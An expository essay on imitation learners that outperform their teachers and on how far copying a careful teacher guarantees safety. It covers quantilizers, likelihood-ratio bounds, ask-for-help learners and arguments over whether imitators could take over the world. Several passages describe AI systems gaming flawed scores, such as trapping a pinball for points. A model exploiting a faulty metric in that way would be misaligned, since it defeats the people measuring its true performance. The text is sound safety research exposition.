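# When imitation learners exceed their teachers, and whether imitation is then still safe

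## Imitation learning and what it means to exceed a teacher

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, acquires a skill from records of a teacher exercising it. The teacher, often called the expert or demonstrator, may be a person, a crowd of people or another program. The learner is trained only to match the records, so one would expect it to end up roughly as good as its teacher, and probably a little worse.

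That is also the usual view in the field. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that people are often confused about how a mere mimic could outperform its expert, and reply that imitation learners generally aren't designed to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an AI safety paper, finds "no reason to believe" that a purely imitative model would generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies. Yet Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on the games of weak chess players, and it could play better than all of them.

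Part of the appeal of imitation is its safety. A good copy of a careful teacher should be careful too. Cohen and Hutter (2021) proved a version of this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*: if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator is bounded. But a learner that beats its teacher must be doing something its teacher does less often or not at all. How much of the safety remains depends on what the learner does differently.

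### Copying as a training objective

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions collected from the teacher. The fitted model takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

Three imaginary delivery drivers often come up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Each time, the driver squeezes past, hangs back briefly and passes with a wide gap, or waits until the cyclist turns off. Compared with waiting, squeezing past saves ten seconds and a wide pass saves six.

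| | Squeezes past | Passes wide | Waits | Average seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Driver B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 6.2 |
| Driver C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 6.4 |
| All three together | 50% | 30% | 20% | 6.8 |

The learner gets the records of all three, in equal amounts and without names. This mixture is the pool. Training then looks for the model that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of thousands of actions gives unmanageably small numbers, so in practice one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flips the sign so that smaller is better:

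loss = −(1/M) × Σ ln q(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here M is the number of recorded pairs, and q(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the action the teacher took in situation sᵢ. With plenty of data, the average for any one situation approaches the cross-entropy between pool and model, −Σ p(a) ln q(a), where p(a) is the frequency of action a in the pool. The cross-entropy is smallest when q equals p.

For the cyclist, a model that reproduces the 50/30/20 split has a cross-entropy of 1.03. A model that gives each action a probability of one third has 1.10. A model that squeezes past 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly has 1.26, the highest of the three, although it would save 8.6 seconds per cyclist and so outperform all three teachers. A model that always squeezes past has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to actions that appear in the records. The formula doesn't include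 time saved, and if anything, training pulls the learner away from the faster habit.

A sequence model extends the same recipe to records in which order matters, such as a text, a game or a whole shift in the van. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the probability of a sequence as a product, with one factor for each item given everything before it:

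π(a₁, …, a_H | x) = π₁(a₁ | x) × π₂(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × π_H(a_H | x, a₁, …, a_{H−1})

Here x is the starting context and H is the length of the sequence. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. Next-token prediction is therefore a special case of behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes the pre-training of language models in the same way, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that supervised fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example answers, also relies mainly on imitation. The van example therefore applies, with larger tables, to much of a chatbot's training.

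Rohatgi and colleagues also give an inequality that sharpens the puzzle. For any measure of quality r that runs from 0 to 1, the learner's average r is at least the teacher's average minus the Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole sequences. This distance is zero when the distributions coincide. The paper presents the inequality as a guarantee that a close copy will not be much worse than its teacher. But it also holds for 1 − r, so a learner can be much better than its teacher only if their distributions differ substantially.

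### From probabilities to behaviour

A trained model only supplies probabilities, and whoever runs it has to decide how to turn them into actions. The obvious way is to draw at random, so that an action with probability 30% occurs 30% of the time. In practice people often reshape the probabilities before drawing, by means of a setting called temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula:

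q_t(a) = q(a)^(1/t) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/t)

Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t, then divides each result by the total so that they sum to one again. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and lower ones concentrate it on the options that were already most likely. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the most likely option, or nearly so.

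Suppose the learner has copied the pool of drivers perfectly. At temperature 1 it squeezes past half the time and saves 6.8 seconds per cyclist, the pool's average. At temperature 0.5 the formula squares each probability, and the 50/30/20 split becomes 65.8/23.7/10.5. The learner now saves 8.0 seconds, more than driver A, the quickest of the three. At temperature zero it squeezes past every time and saves 10 seconds, though it hasn't been retrained or told that time matters.

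The shift also compounds over a sequence. At temperature 0.5, the learner is only 1.3 times as likely to squeeze past each cyclist as it is at temperature 1. But if encounters are independent, it squeezes past ten cyclists in a row in about fifteen of every thousand runs of ten, compared with about one in a thousand at temperature 1.

### Better than whom, and at what

"The model outperforms humans" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

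Beating the average teacher is the weakest claim, and a learner can do it just by copying its data. If driver A had supplied 80% of the records and the other two drivers 10% each, a perfect copy at temperature 1 would save 7.5 seconds, against 6.8 for the three drivers averaged as individuals, because it would copy the best driver most often. Testing the claim therefore requires knowing both the average over teachers and each teacher's share of the data.

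Beating the best teacher is harder, and this is the puzzling sense of exceeding a teacher. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence and define it as earning a higher average reward than the best single expert on a chosen distribution of test situations. They prove that a perfect copy never achieves it when every expert labels every kind of situation equally often. The copy's distribution is then the plain average of the experts' distributions, so its reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Transcendence therefore requires something besides perfect copying. In the van example it was the temperature, but there are other candidates, such as teachers who each label mainly the situations they know.

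A learner must also be compared with the teacher it copied, which may not be human. *DriveZero* (2026) presents a camera-based driving system whose larger version scores 95.3 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark, above the human drivers' 94.8. But the system learned by copying DriveRL, a program that had access to the true positions of everything in the scene and scores 95.8, so it did not exceed its teacher.

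A learner can also exceed its teachers in breadth. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which hardly any single person can do. It doesn't need to be brilliant in any of them. Suppose each of the three drivers knows a different third of the city and takes four minutes to find an address there, but ten minutes anywhere else. Each driver averages eight minutes. A learner that takes five minutes everywhere has a better average than any of them, though on every street it is slower than the driver who knows that area. Whether it has exceeded its teachers depends on whether we compare it with each teacher across all tasks or with the best teacher for each task.

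The remaining ambiguity is about what to measure. Most comparisons use a single number. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) sets a much stricter standard, requiring the learner to do at least as well as the demonstration on every cost feature separately, for example by landing a spacecraft both more precisely and more smoothly. Such a learner is acceptable to anyone whose idea of cost rises with those features, however they weigh them, but the guarantee covers only the listed features.

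### Score and hidden loss

Suppose the delivery company records how long each round takes and nothing else. Time saved is then the score, the measured quantity on which people compare learner and teacher. The drivers also have habits that the company never asked for, such as sometimes waiting behind a cyclist when they could have forced their way through, perhaps from kindness or fear of losing their licence. If one squeeze in ten thousand knocks a cyclist down, and the other two actions never do, the pool injures one cyclist in every twenty thousand encounters. Harm like this, which the score does not record and nobody specified, is hidden loss. It is small only because of how the drivers happen to behave.

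NAVSIM offers a real score to look at. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a planned route through a traffic scene gets zero if the car causes a collision with a road user or leaves the drivable area, and only half marks if it hits a static object. What remains is a weighted average of progress along the route (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). The results in *FPD-Drive* (2026) show where recent systems overtake people on it:

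| | No collisions | Stays on road | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| FPD-Drive-Pro | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.1 | 97.4 | 100 | 95.5 |

The system beats the human on total score by getting further along the road, though it does slightly worse on each of the three safety measures. Its training used the benchmark's own metrics, so it is not a pure clone, and it illustrates the ambiguity of "better" rather than the puzzle about copying. The human's perfect safety scores should also be read with caution, because the benchmark's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. The weights imply that a failure on time to collision alone caps a scene at 7/12, or about 0.58, so any scene where the human failed a safety test would have been removed. That left progress as practically the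 only measure on which a machine could beat the human.

None of this is hidden loss yet, because the table shows the safety scores. But a loss could be hidden in the gap a car leaves when it overtakes a bicycle. NAVSIM penalises hitting the bicycle but has no term for the width of the gap, and a car driving parallel to a cyclist a hand's breadth away is not on a collision course. A learner could therefore halve the gap and keep its score. Faulty measures seem to be common in this area. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran eight sanity checks on published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws. They think the same checks apply to performance metrics in general.

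In reinforcement learning, the score is itself the training objective. The designer supplies a reward, and the learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get more of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a language model that learned to reason this way, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting and no human solutions to copy. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The same paper argues that copying human reasoning caps performance at the level of the examples, and Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. But trial and error can also lead to hidden loss that a perfect copy would avoid. If mounting the pavement saved twelve seconds, a van trained by trial and error on time alone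 would tend to do it, whereas a perfect copy of the drivers would not, since none of them ever did.

Learners that exceed their teachers by imitation fall somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from the score alone. The van at temperature zero squeezes past every cyclist, beating its best teacher by 2.2 seconds and injuring cyclists at twice the pool's rate. In a second town, the van learns from three drivers who each pass wide 60% of the time, wait 30% and squeeze past 10%, and who each save 4.6 seconds. At temperature zero it always passes wide, saves six seconds and again beats every teacher, but injures nobody. The training method and the sampling rule are the same in both towns. For each way of exceeding a teacher, we therefore need to ask whether the changes in behaviour that raise the score also increase hidden loss and, if they do, whether the teachers' own record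 still limits by how much.

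## Why copying a safe teacher is thought to be safe

The most ambitious claim for the safety of imitation is that even a very advanced system would probably not cause human extinction if it had only learned to copy people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and of those who might, very few would then let everyone die. A learner that did both would be a bad copy of a human and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced learner will probably copy well, so it probably won't do this.

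Imitation is attractive partly because nobody has to write down what counts as a disaster. The learner picks up its teacher's caution, even about dangers that nobody thought of. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with training a system to pursue long-term goals as competently as possible, which they do consider an extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. Most of their paper responds to six arguments that imitation is unsafe, mainly scenarios in which a planner arises inside the learner and takes control of its behaviour.

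### What the argument assumes

Vasco Grilo shared an earlier version of the paper in a forum post, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Grilo, 2024). In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so this history is weak evidence about who would do it given the chance. Grilo replied that most people stop caring about more wealth at some point and that people usually gain power slowly, so a good imitator would do the same. Barnett doubted this, but agreed that imitation is probably safe because he thought imitators were unlikely to become powerful enough to take over.

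That reason is weaker when a learner exceeds its teachers. The learner may be able to do things that none of them could, and the records don't show how they would have used such an ability. Perhaps their restraint in small matters carries over to large ones, as Grilo expects, but that is an extrapolation beyond what anyone has observed.

Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people do want most of humanity dead, and that a learner could copy them. Grilo answered that such people won't be training the leading models, which copy most of humanity. But models that learn from most of humanity's writing also learn from theirs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related point about ability, arguing that because developers train AI on almost all written text, one can't assume that it will be only as capable as a single human. A perfect copy of the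 people who wrote that text would act like an extremist about as often as extremists appear among them, but a learner that changes the proportions could do so less often or more often.

Cohen and Hutter describe the target of imitation training as "indistinguishability from humans". A learner that outscores all its teachers has missed that target, because it can be told apart from them by its score. We can then no longer infer that it copied its teachers' harmlessness from the fact that it copies well. It may still be harmless, since a learner could play superhuman chess and have no more interest in ruling the world than an ordinary person does.

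A learner may do more harm than its teacher even if statistical tests can barely tell them apart. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers tests that flag some texts. A test's advantage is the gap between how often it flags the teacher's text and how often it flags the learner's. For texts of n tokens and tests that examine k tokens at a time, the advantage is at most √(k × KL / 2n), where KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. So if training makes KL small, no such test works well. But suppose the van injures one cyclist in 10,000 and the drivers it imitates injure one in 20,000. A test that flags injuries has an advantage of only 0.00005, although the van injures cyclists twice as often. For rare harms we need the ratio between the two frequencies, because the difference can be tiny even when the ratio is large.

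### The likelihood-ratio bound

Let T(a) be the probability that the teacher takes action a, L(a) the probability that the learner does, and C(a) the hidden loss that the action causes, which is zero or more. Then

expected loss of learner = Σ L(a) C(a) = Σ [L(a)/T(a)] × T(a) C(a) ≤ R × Σ T(a) C(a)

where R is the largest likelihood ratio L(a)/T(a) over all actions. The middle step multiplies and divides by T(a), which works only if the teacher sometimes takes every action that the learner takes. The last step replaces every ratio by the largest one. This can't lower the sum, because no C(a) is negative. The final sum is the teacher's own expected loss, so the learner's expected loss is at most R times the teacher's. For an exact copy, R is 1.

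We can use this bound without knowing C, so it fairly captures the intuition that copying a careful teacher is safe. But R is a worst case, because the learner's loss reaches R times the teacher's only if all the loss comes from the actions whose probability the learner has increased by the largest factor. For the van at temperature zero, R is 2 in the first town, and injuries do double. In the second town, where the van always passes wide instead of 60% of the time, R is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, but injuries fall to zero.

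Without information about C, no factor smaller than R can be guaranteed, because any learner could face a hidden loss that falls entirely on its most amplified action, and for that loss the factor is exactly R. This case is plausible because an action often scores well by using up something the score leaves out, as squeezing past a cyclist uses up the cyclist's safety margin.

The same inequality holds for any other quantity that is never negative, including the score, so the worst-case factor R must be at least the ratio of the learner's score to the pool's. The van at temperature zero saves 1.47 times as many seconds as its pool, so its R is at least 1.47. If R is 1, the learner can't beat the pool at all in those situations. Beating the pool doesn't show whether the extra behaviour is harmful.

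### Quantilizers

If the factor can't be 1, a designer can still choose it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule called a quantilizer for this purpose, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The quantilizer ranks the teacher's possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. These actions together had probability q, and their probabilities must now sum to one, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. Every other action gets probability zero, except that an action on the borderline is partly included. The expected hidden loss is therefore at most ten times the teacher's for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

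Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on its factor has a higher expected score. In the first town, an 0.8-quantilizer drops the slowest fifth of the pool's behaviour, which is waiting. It squeezes past 62.5% of the time, passes wide 37.5% of the time and saves 8.5 seconds per cyclist, with a factor of 1.25. Lowering the sampling temperature instead gains slightly less score for the risk it adds. At temperature 0.5, sampling saves only 8.0 seconds per cyclist and has a factor of 1.32, because it still waits sometimes and squeezes past more often than the quantilizer does.

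The guarantee weakens when decisions come in sequences, because likelihood ratios multiply. A van that doubles its rate of squeezing past is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as the pool to do it ten times in a row. If each encounter adds a separate loss, total expected loss still only doubles. But if the loss depends on the pattern, as when ten squeezes in a row drive cyclists off that road for good, the worst-case factor is 1,024. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to chains of decisions by treating the unknown loss as a penalty added at each step, and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy. The extension therefore covers injuries that add up across separate encounters, but not losses that depend on the pattern, such as cyclists abandoning the road.

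MIRI also mentions trouble when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out why. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit reward, which is the score, and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. The implicit reward can be negative, like hidden loss, but it can also be a hidden benefit. The only thing we know about it is that the teacher's average hidden loss, after subtracting hidden benefits, is at most k. Which strategy then has the best guaranteed result depends on how good and how bad the hidden effects of a single action can be:

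| Hidden effects of one action | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits limited, harms unlimited | Quantilizing (with exact copying as the case q = 1) |
| Harms limited, benefits unlimited | Either the highest-scoring action or exact copying |
| Both unlimited | Exact copying only |

Unlimited benefits can conceal losses in the teacher's average. Suppose that waiting behind a cyclist shields them from the traffic behind and prevents one injury in every 4,000 cases. Per 20,000 encounters, the pool then causes one injury by squeezing past and prevents one by waiting, so its net hidden loss is zero. At temperature zero, the van still squeezes past but no longer waits, and it injures one cyclist in 10,000. No multiple of the pool's loss can bound the van's, because any multiple of zero is zero. If we know that one action can prevent at most c of harm, Carey can correct for this by subtracting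 a further (1 − q)c/q from the guarantee. If we don't, only exact copying preserves the teacher's balance of harms and benefits.

When hidden effects can only be harmful, the guarantee is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. For the first town, we can measure k in seconds by deciding how much driving time an injury is worth. The guarantee is then 10 − 2k for always squeezing past, 8.5 − 1.25k for the 0.8-quantilizer and 6.8 − k for exact copying. Always squeezing past is best if an injury counts for less than 11 hours of driving time, the 0.8-quantilizer is best between 11 and 38 hours, and exact copying is best above 38 hours. But above 38 hours, the injuries outweigh the time saved even with exact copying, so someone who takes injuries that seriously should probably look for better teachers.

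Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with a deliberately faulty score. In the first, a car has to get over a hill quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In the second, a robot has to hop far without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. The third is video pinball, where a known trick is to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. The score counts those points, but the true reward penalizes the trick. In all three games, reinforcement learners got high scores but poor true results, and quantilizers got better true results. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

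Pinball was the only game of the three where the theory gives a guarantee, since the hidden penalty there can't turn into a benefit. So the experiments don't neatly confirm the theory. This may be because the quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of the best games, and only approximated the rule in the theorems. The experiments do support the weaker claim that staying near human play prevents the worst exploitation of a faulty score.

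### Three possible outcomes

The bound shows what the teacher's record can still guarantee for each way a learner might exceed its teacher. Hidden loss is unchanged if the learner takes every action as often as the teacher does. It grows by at most a known factor if the largest likelihood ratio is finite and we can calculate it. It has no bound if the learner leaves the teacher's support (does something the teacher never does), or if the ratio grows without limit, as it can over ever longer sequences.

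The table below compares the van's options for a single encounter with a cyclist. For the last column, we assume that only squeezing past causes injuries, which we wouldn't know in practice.

| Learner | Seconds saved | Worst-case factor | Injuries compared with its pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, first town | 6.8 | 1 | the same |
| 0.8-quantilizer, first town | 8.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
| Temperature 0.5, first town | 8.0 | 1.32 | 1.32 times |
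| Temperature zero, first town | 10 | 2 | 2 times |
| Temperature zero, second town | 6 | 1.67 | none |
| Mounts the pavement | 12 | no bound | unknown |

"No bound" means that the teacher's record doesn't limit how much harm an action could do, though the action might still be harmless, such as driving onto an empty pavement. Carey restates Taylor's proof that any strategy that gives some probability to an action outside the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly under some hidden loss consistent with everything the teacher did. This happens easily when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. If a teacher's steering angle is slightly random, the probability of any exact angle is zero, so a learner that always picks one best angle formally has no guarantee. Practical guarantees for such learners need an extra assumption, for example that nearly equal angles cause nearly equal harm.

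The copy is also being compared with the pool, which may be worse than its most careful member. Driver C squeezes past only 40% of the time, so an exact copy of the pool injures 1.25 times as many cyclists as driver C would. An unchanged loss is reassuring only if the pool's loss was acceptable.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Does training make the largest ratio small? It controls a related quantity, but in the wrong direction for safety. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

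KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio P/Q, taken over what P does. KL(teacher‖learner) is large if the learner assigns low probability to something the teacher often does. KL(learner‖teacher) is more relevant to harm, because it is large if the learner often does something that is unlikely for the teacher.

Behavioural cloning minimises cross-entropy, which equals KL(teacher‖learner) plus a constant, the teacher's own randomness. That constant is 1.03 for the drivers in the first town. Suppose that a learner mounts the pavement in 1% of encounters and otherwise copies the pool. Its cross-entropy is 1.04, only 0.01 above the minimum. But its KL(learner‖teacher) is infinite and its worst-case factor has no bound, because the drivers never mount the pavement. The 0.8-quantilizer has an infinite training loss, because it never waits and the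 drivers sometimes do, but its KL(learner‖teacher) is only 0.22 and its factor only 1.25. The quantilizer therefore does far worse on the training objective than the first learner, although only the quantilizer has a safety guarantee.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a good imitator has reason to make the more dangerous mistake, which is to leave some probability on actions the teacher would never take. In an unfamiliar situation, it doesn't know enough to rule out many of these actions, so it should give them some probability. They also show that closeness in KL divergence doesn't carry over from one system to the next. Suppose that the teacher never takes some action, an imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and a third system copies the imitator exactly. Each copy looks close to the system it copies, but KL(third system‖teacher)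 is infinite. This matters when developers try to keep a reinforcement learning system safe by holding it close to an imitator.

Theory about language models confirms that training can produce a model that seldom misses what its teachers do. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how often the data contain a sequence that is more than N times as likely under the data's distribution as under the model. It proves that next-token training can make such sequences rare even while the cross-entropy still looks poor, and the bound doesn't explicitly depend on sequence length. This is good for ability, but safety depends on the inverse ratio, the model's probability divided by the teachers'. That ratio can still be large, because a model can cover everything its teachers do while adding a little of what they don't.

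Even a small KL(learner‖teacher), the better of the two directions, wouldn't guarantee a small R, because it is an average and R is a maximum. If a particular disaster has a probability of one in a billion under the teacher and one in a thousand under the learner, and the two otherwise behave alike, KL(learner‖teacher) is only about 0.013, even though the disaster is a million times as likely under the learner.

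### A learner that asks for help

One way to control how a learner exceeds its teacher is to have it hand over to the teacher when it is unsure. Cohen and Hutter's 2021 theorem is about a learner of this kind, which they designed with Neel Nanda. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the teacher, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the teacher act. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most credible models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the teacher to choose.

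Suppose two credible models of a driver remain. One gives a 50% chance of squeezing past, 30% of passing wide and 20% of waiting, and the other gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The learner uses the lower probability for each action, so it squeezes past 40% of the time, passes wide 30% and waits 20%. It asks the driver the remaining 10% of the time. If either model gives mounting the pavement zero probability, the learner never does it unprompted. An ordinary imitator would average the two models, so it might mount the pavement even if only one model gave that a positive probability.

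As long as the true model is among the credible ones, the learner on its own never takes an action with higher probability than the teacher would. If the learner asks the teacher with probability θ, the teacher may choose that same action, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the teacher's. For a single decision, this is the likelihood-ratio bound with a factor close to 1. Over many decisions the small excesses can multiply, and most of the difficulty is in showing that θ shrinks fast enough.

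Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the learner's lifetime is finite, where θ is the probability that the learner asks the teacher. The learner may therefore ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. They also bound KL(learner‖teacher), the direction that ordinary training does not target, and show that its average per step goes to zero. Their main theorem is that the less likely an event is under the teacher, the lower the upper bound on its probability under the learner. The theorem does not require the environment to reset, so it covers a learner that cannot start over after crashing its only van.

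The theorem has three main conditions. First, the learner's list of models must include the true teacher, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is unrealistic when the teacher is a person. Second, someone must set a caution parameter, α, well below the true model's prior weight, w, without knowing w. Even then, the true model may drop out of the credible set with probability up to α/w, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Third, the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the teacher takes it.

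The limit is also extremely loose. With three possible actions, a w of 0.1, an α of 0.01 and a run of 1,000 steps, the published formula gives a limit below 100% only for events whose probability under the teacher has nearly 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that this kind of protection is possible in principle, but it doesn't supply a number that anyone could use in a safety case.

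In practice the learner may do much better. Cohen and Hutter tested the learner on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. But the test guaranteed that the true model was among the candidates, and half a million is very few compared with the number of possible models of a human.

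The main practical worry is how fast the number of questions grows with the number of candidate models. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case. The learner has N models of the teacher, only one of which is right, and faces N decisions. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, following any of the wrong models would lead to the same catastrophe. On each of the others, the correct action would be catastrophic according to one wrong model. The learner can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed and added that the bound in the paper is even worse. It grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w multiplies it by about sixteen. But Cohen thought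 the case far-fetched, because most wrong models of a real person would make ordinary mistakes early on and be ruled out.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched a scheme in the same discussion that needs fewer questions. The learner acts whenever the weight behind one option exceeds the weight behind the other by more than the total weight of all treacherous models, and otherwise asks the teacher. If the teacher never acts at random, the learner needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total weight of the treacherous models and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The number of questions therefore depends on how plausible the treacherous models are compared with the true one. Christiano thought the ratio ε/δ could still be astronomically large.

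The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule for when to ask. The learner asks a mentor when a situation is too far from those it has already asked about, and otherwise acts on its own. The aim is for the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to be nearly as high as the mentor's. That chance is the product of the chances at every step, so a low average risk per step isn't enough. At a risk of one in 10,000 per step, a learner would have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps.

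None of this makes a pure imitator better than its teacher. The limit of 1 + θ applies to the score as well as to hidden loss, so any advantage Cohen and Hutter's learner could have on a single decision also disappears as it stops asking questions.

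## Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

Teachers make mistakes, but they rarely make the same mistake every time. A learner that does whatever its teachers usually do will avoid most of their mistakes, so it can be better than any of them. Researchers noticed this in some of the first experiments with behavioural cloning.

### The clean-up effect

Donald Michie coined the term behavioural cloning in 1993. Early work focused on skills that people can demonstrate but can't fully put into words. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) lists experiments in which programs cloned people who balanced poles, flew simulated aircraft, operated cranes or ran a machine that cuts metal with electric sparks. In each domain, a clone occasionally surpassed the person it had copied, which researchers called the clean-up effect.

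The flying experiments show how this happens. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log everything a pilot did, and built an autopilot from the logs. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, turning back and landing. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) explains that the researchers cloned each pilot separately because people fly the same route in different ways. A program turned each pilot's log into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules for moving the controls.

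A tree with enough branches can reproduce every action in the log, including the twitches. The researchers therefore pruned the trees more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest trees that still worked. Once a branch is removed, the tree responds to all the situations that the branch used to separate with the most common action among them. Lapses of attention and the corrections that followed them were rarely the most common action, so pruning removed them, and the autopilot flew very smoothly.

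But pruning can remove precautions that a pilot seldom needs along with the pilot's twitches. If a branch mattered only in an emergency, and no emergency came up in the test flights, the researchers could cut it without noticing the loss. Bain and Sammut report that clones can fail completely in situations outside their training data, but this may be because the pilots never demonstrated what to do there, not because pruning removed anything important.

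A clone can also do its job well in a style quite different from its teacher's. In Bratko's own experiment, a student balanced a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. The clone also balanced the pole well, but it changed direction about five times as often as the student. On a real cart this might wear out the motor, but the experiment didn't measure wear.

The effect also appears in neural networks. Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, asked 25 amateurs to fly three stunts in a simulator and cloned their flying. In one stunt, the Split-S, the best clone flew five times, and four of those flights ranked in the top quarter of the human attempts, though not necessarily above the best of them. This clone learned from only the best 90% of attempts, so selection may explain part of its advantage. In another stunt,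 the Half Cuban Eight, a clone trained on all the attempts did nearly as well as the best clone, so selection seems to have mattered less there.

### Models of judges

Psychologists had found something similar two decades before the flying experiments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their results on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict that psychologist's judgments. This is a simple form of behavioural cloning, because the fitting used only the psychologist's judgments and not the true diagnoses. The models were still generally more accurate than the psychologists, even on patients not used in the fitting.

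The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently, and a formula doesn't. Researchers make this precise with the lens model, in which a judge's accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum, and G is how closely the judge's weights agree with the best ones. C measures whatever the judge knows that no weighted sum captures. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) explains that replacing the judge with a model sets Rₛ to 1. The last term then becomes zero, and the accuracy is G × Rₑ.

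Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.43 and the model's is 0.54. But if C is above about 0.23, the judge is more accurate than the model, because some of the judge's apparent inconsistency is knowledge that the model leaves out along with the noise.

In practice, models of judges usually do better than the judges. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled many such studies and found this pattern, particularly where there was an objective standard of accuracy. So whatever judges know beyond the weighted sum seems, on average, to improve their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduces it.

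It's less clear how much of the model's success comes from the judge. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argues that weighted sums beat clinical intuition even when the weights aren't optimal. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a paper from the Oregon Research Institute, reports cases where random weights beat both judges and models of judges, provided each weight had the right sign. In those cases, the judge's finer habits, such as how much weight to give each factor, added nothing to accuracy. If a judge's caution lies in such habits, a model can lose it and still predict accurately.

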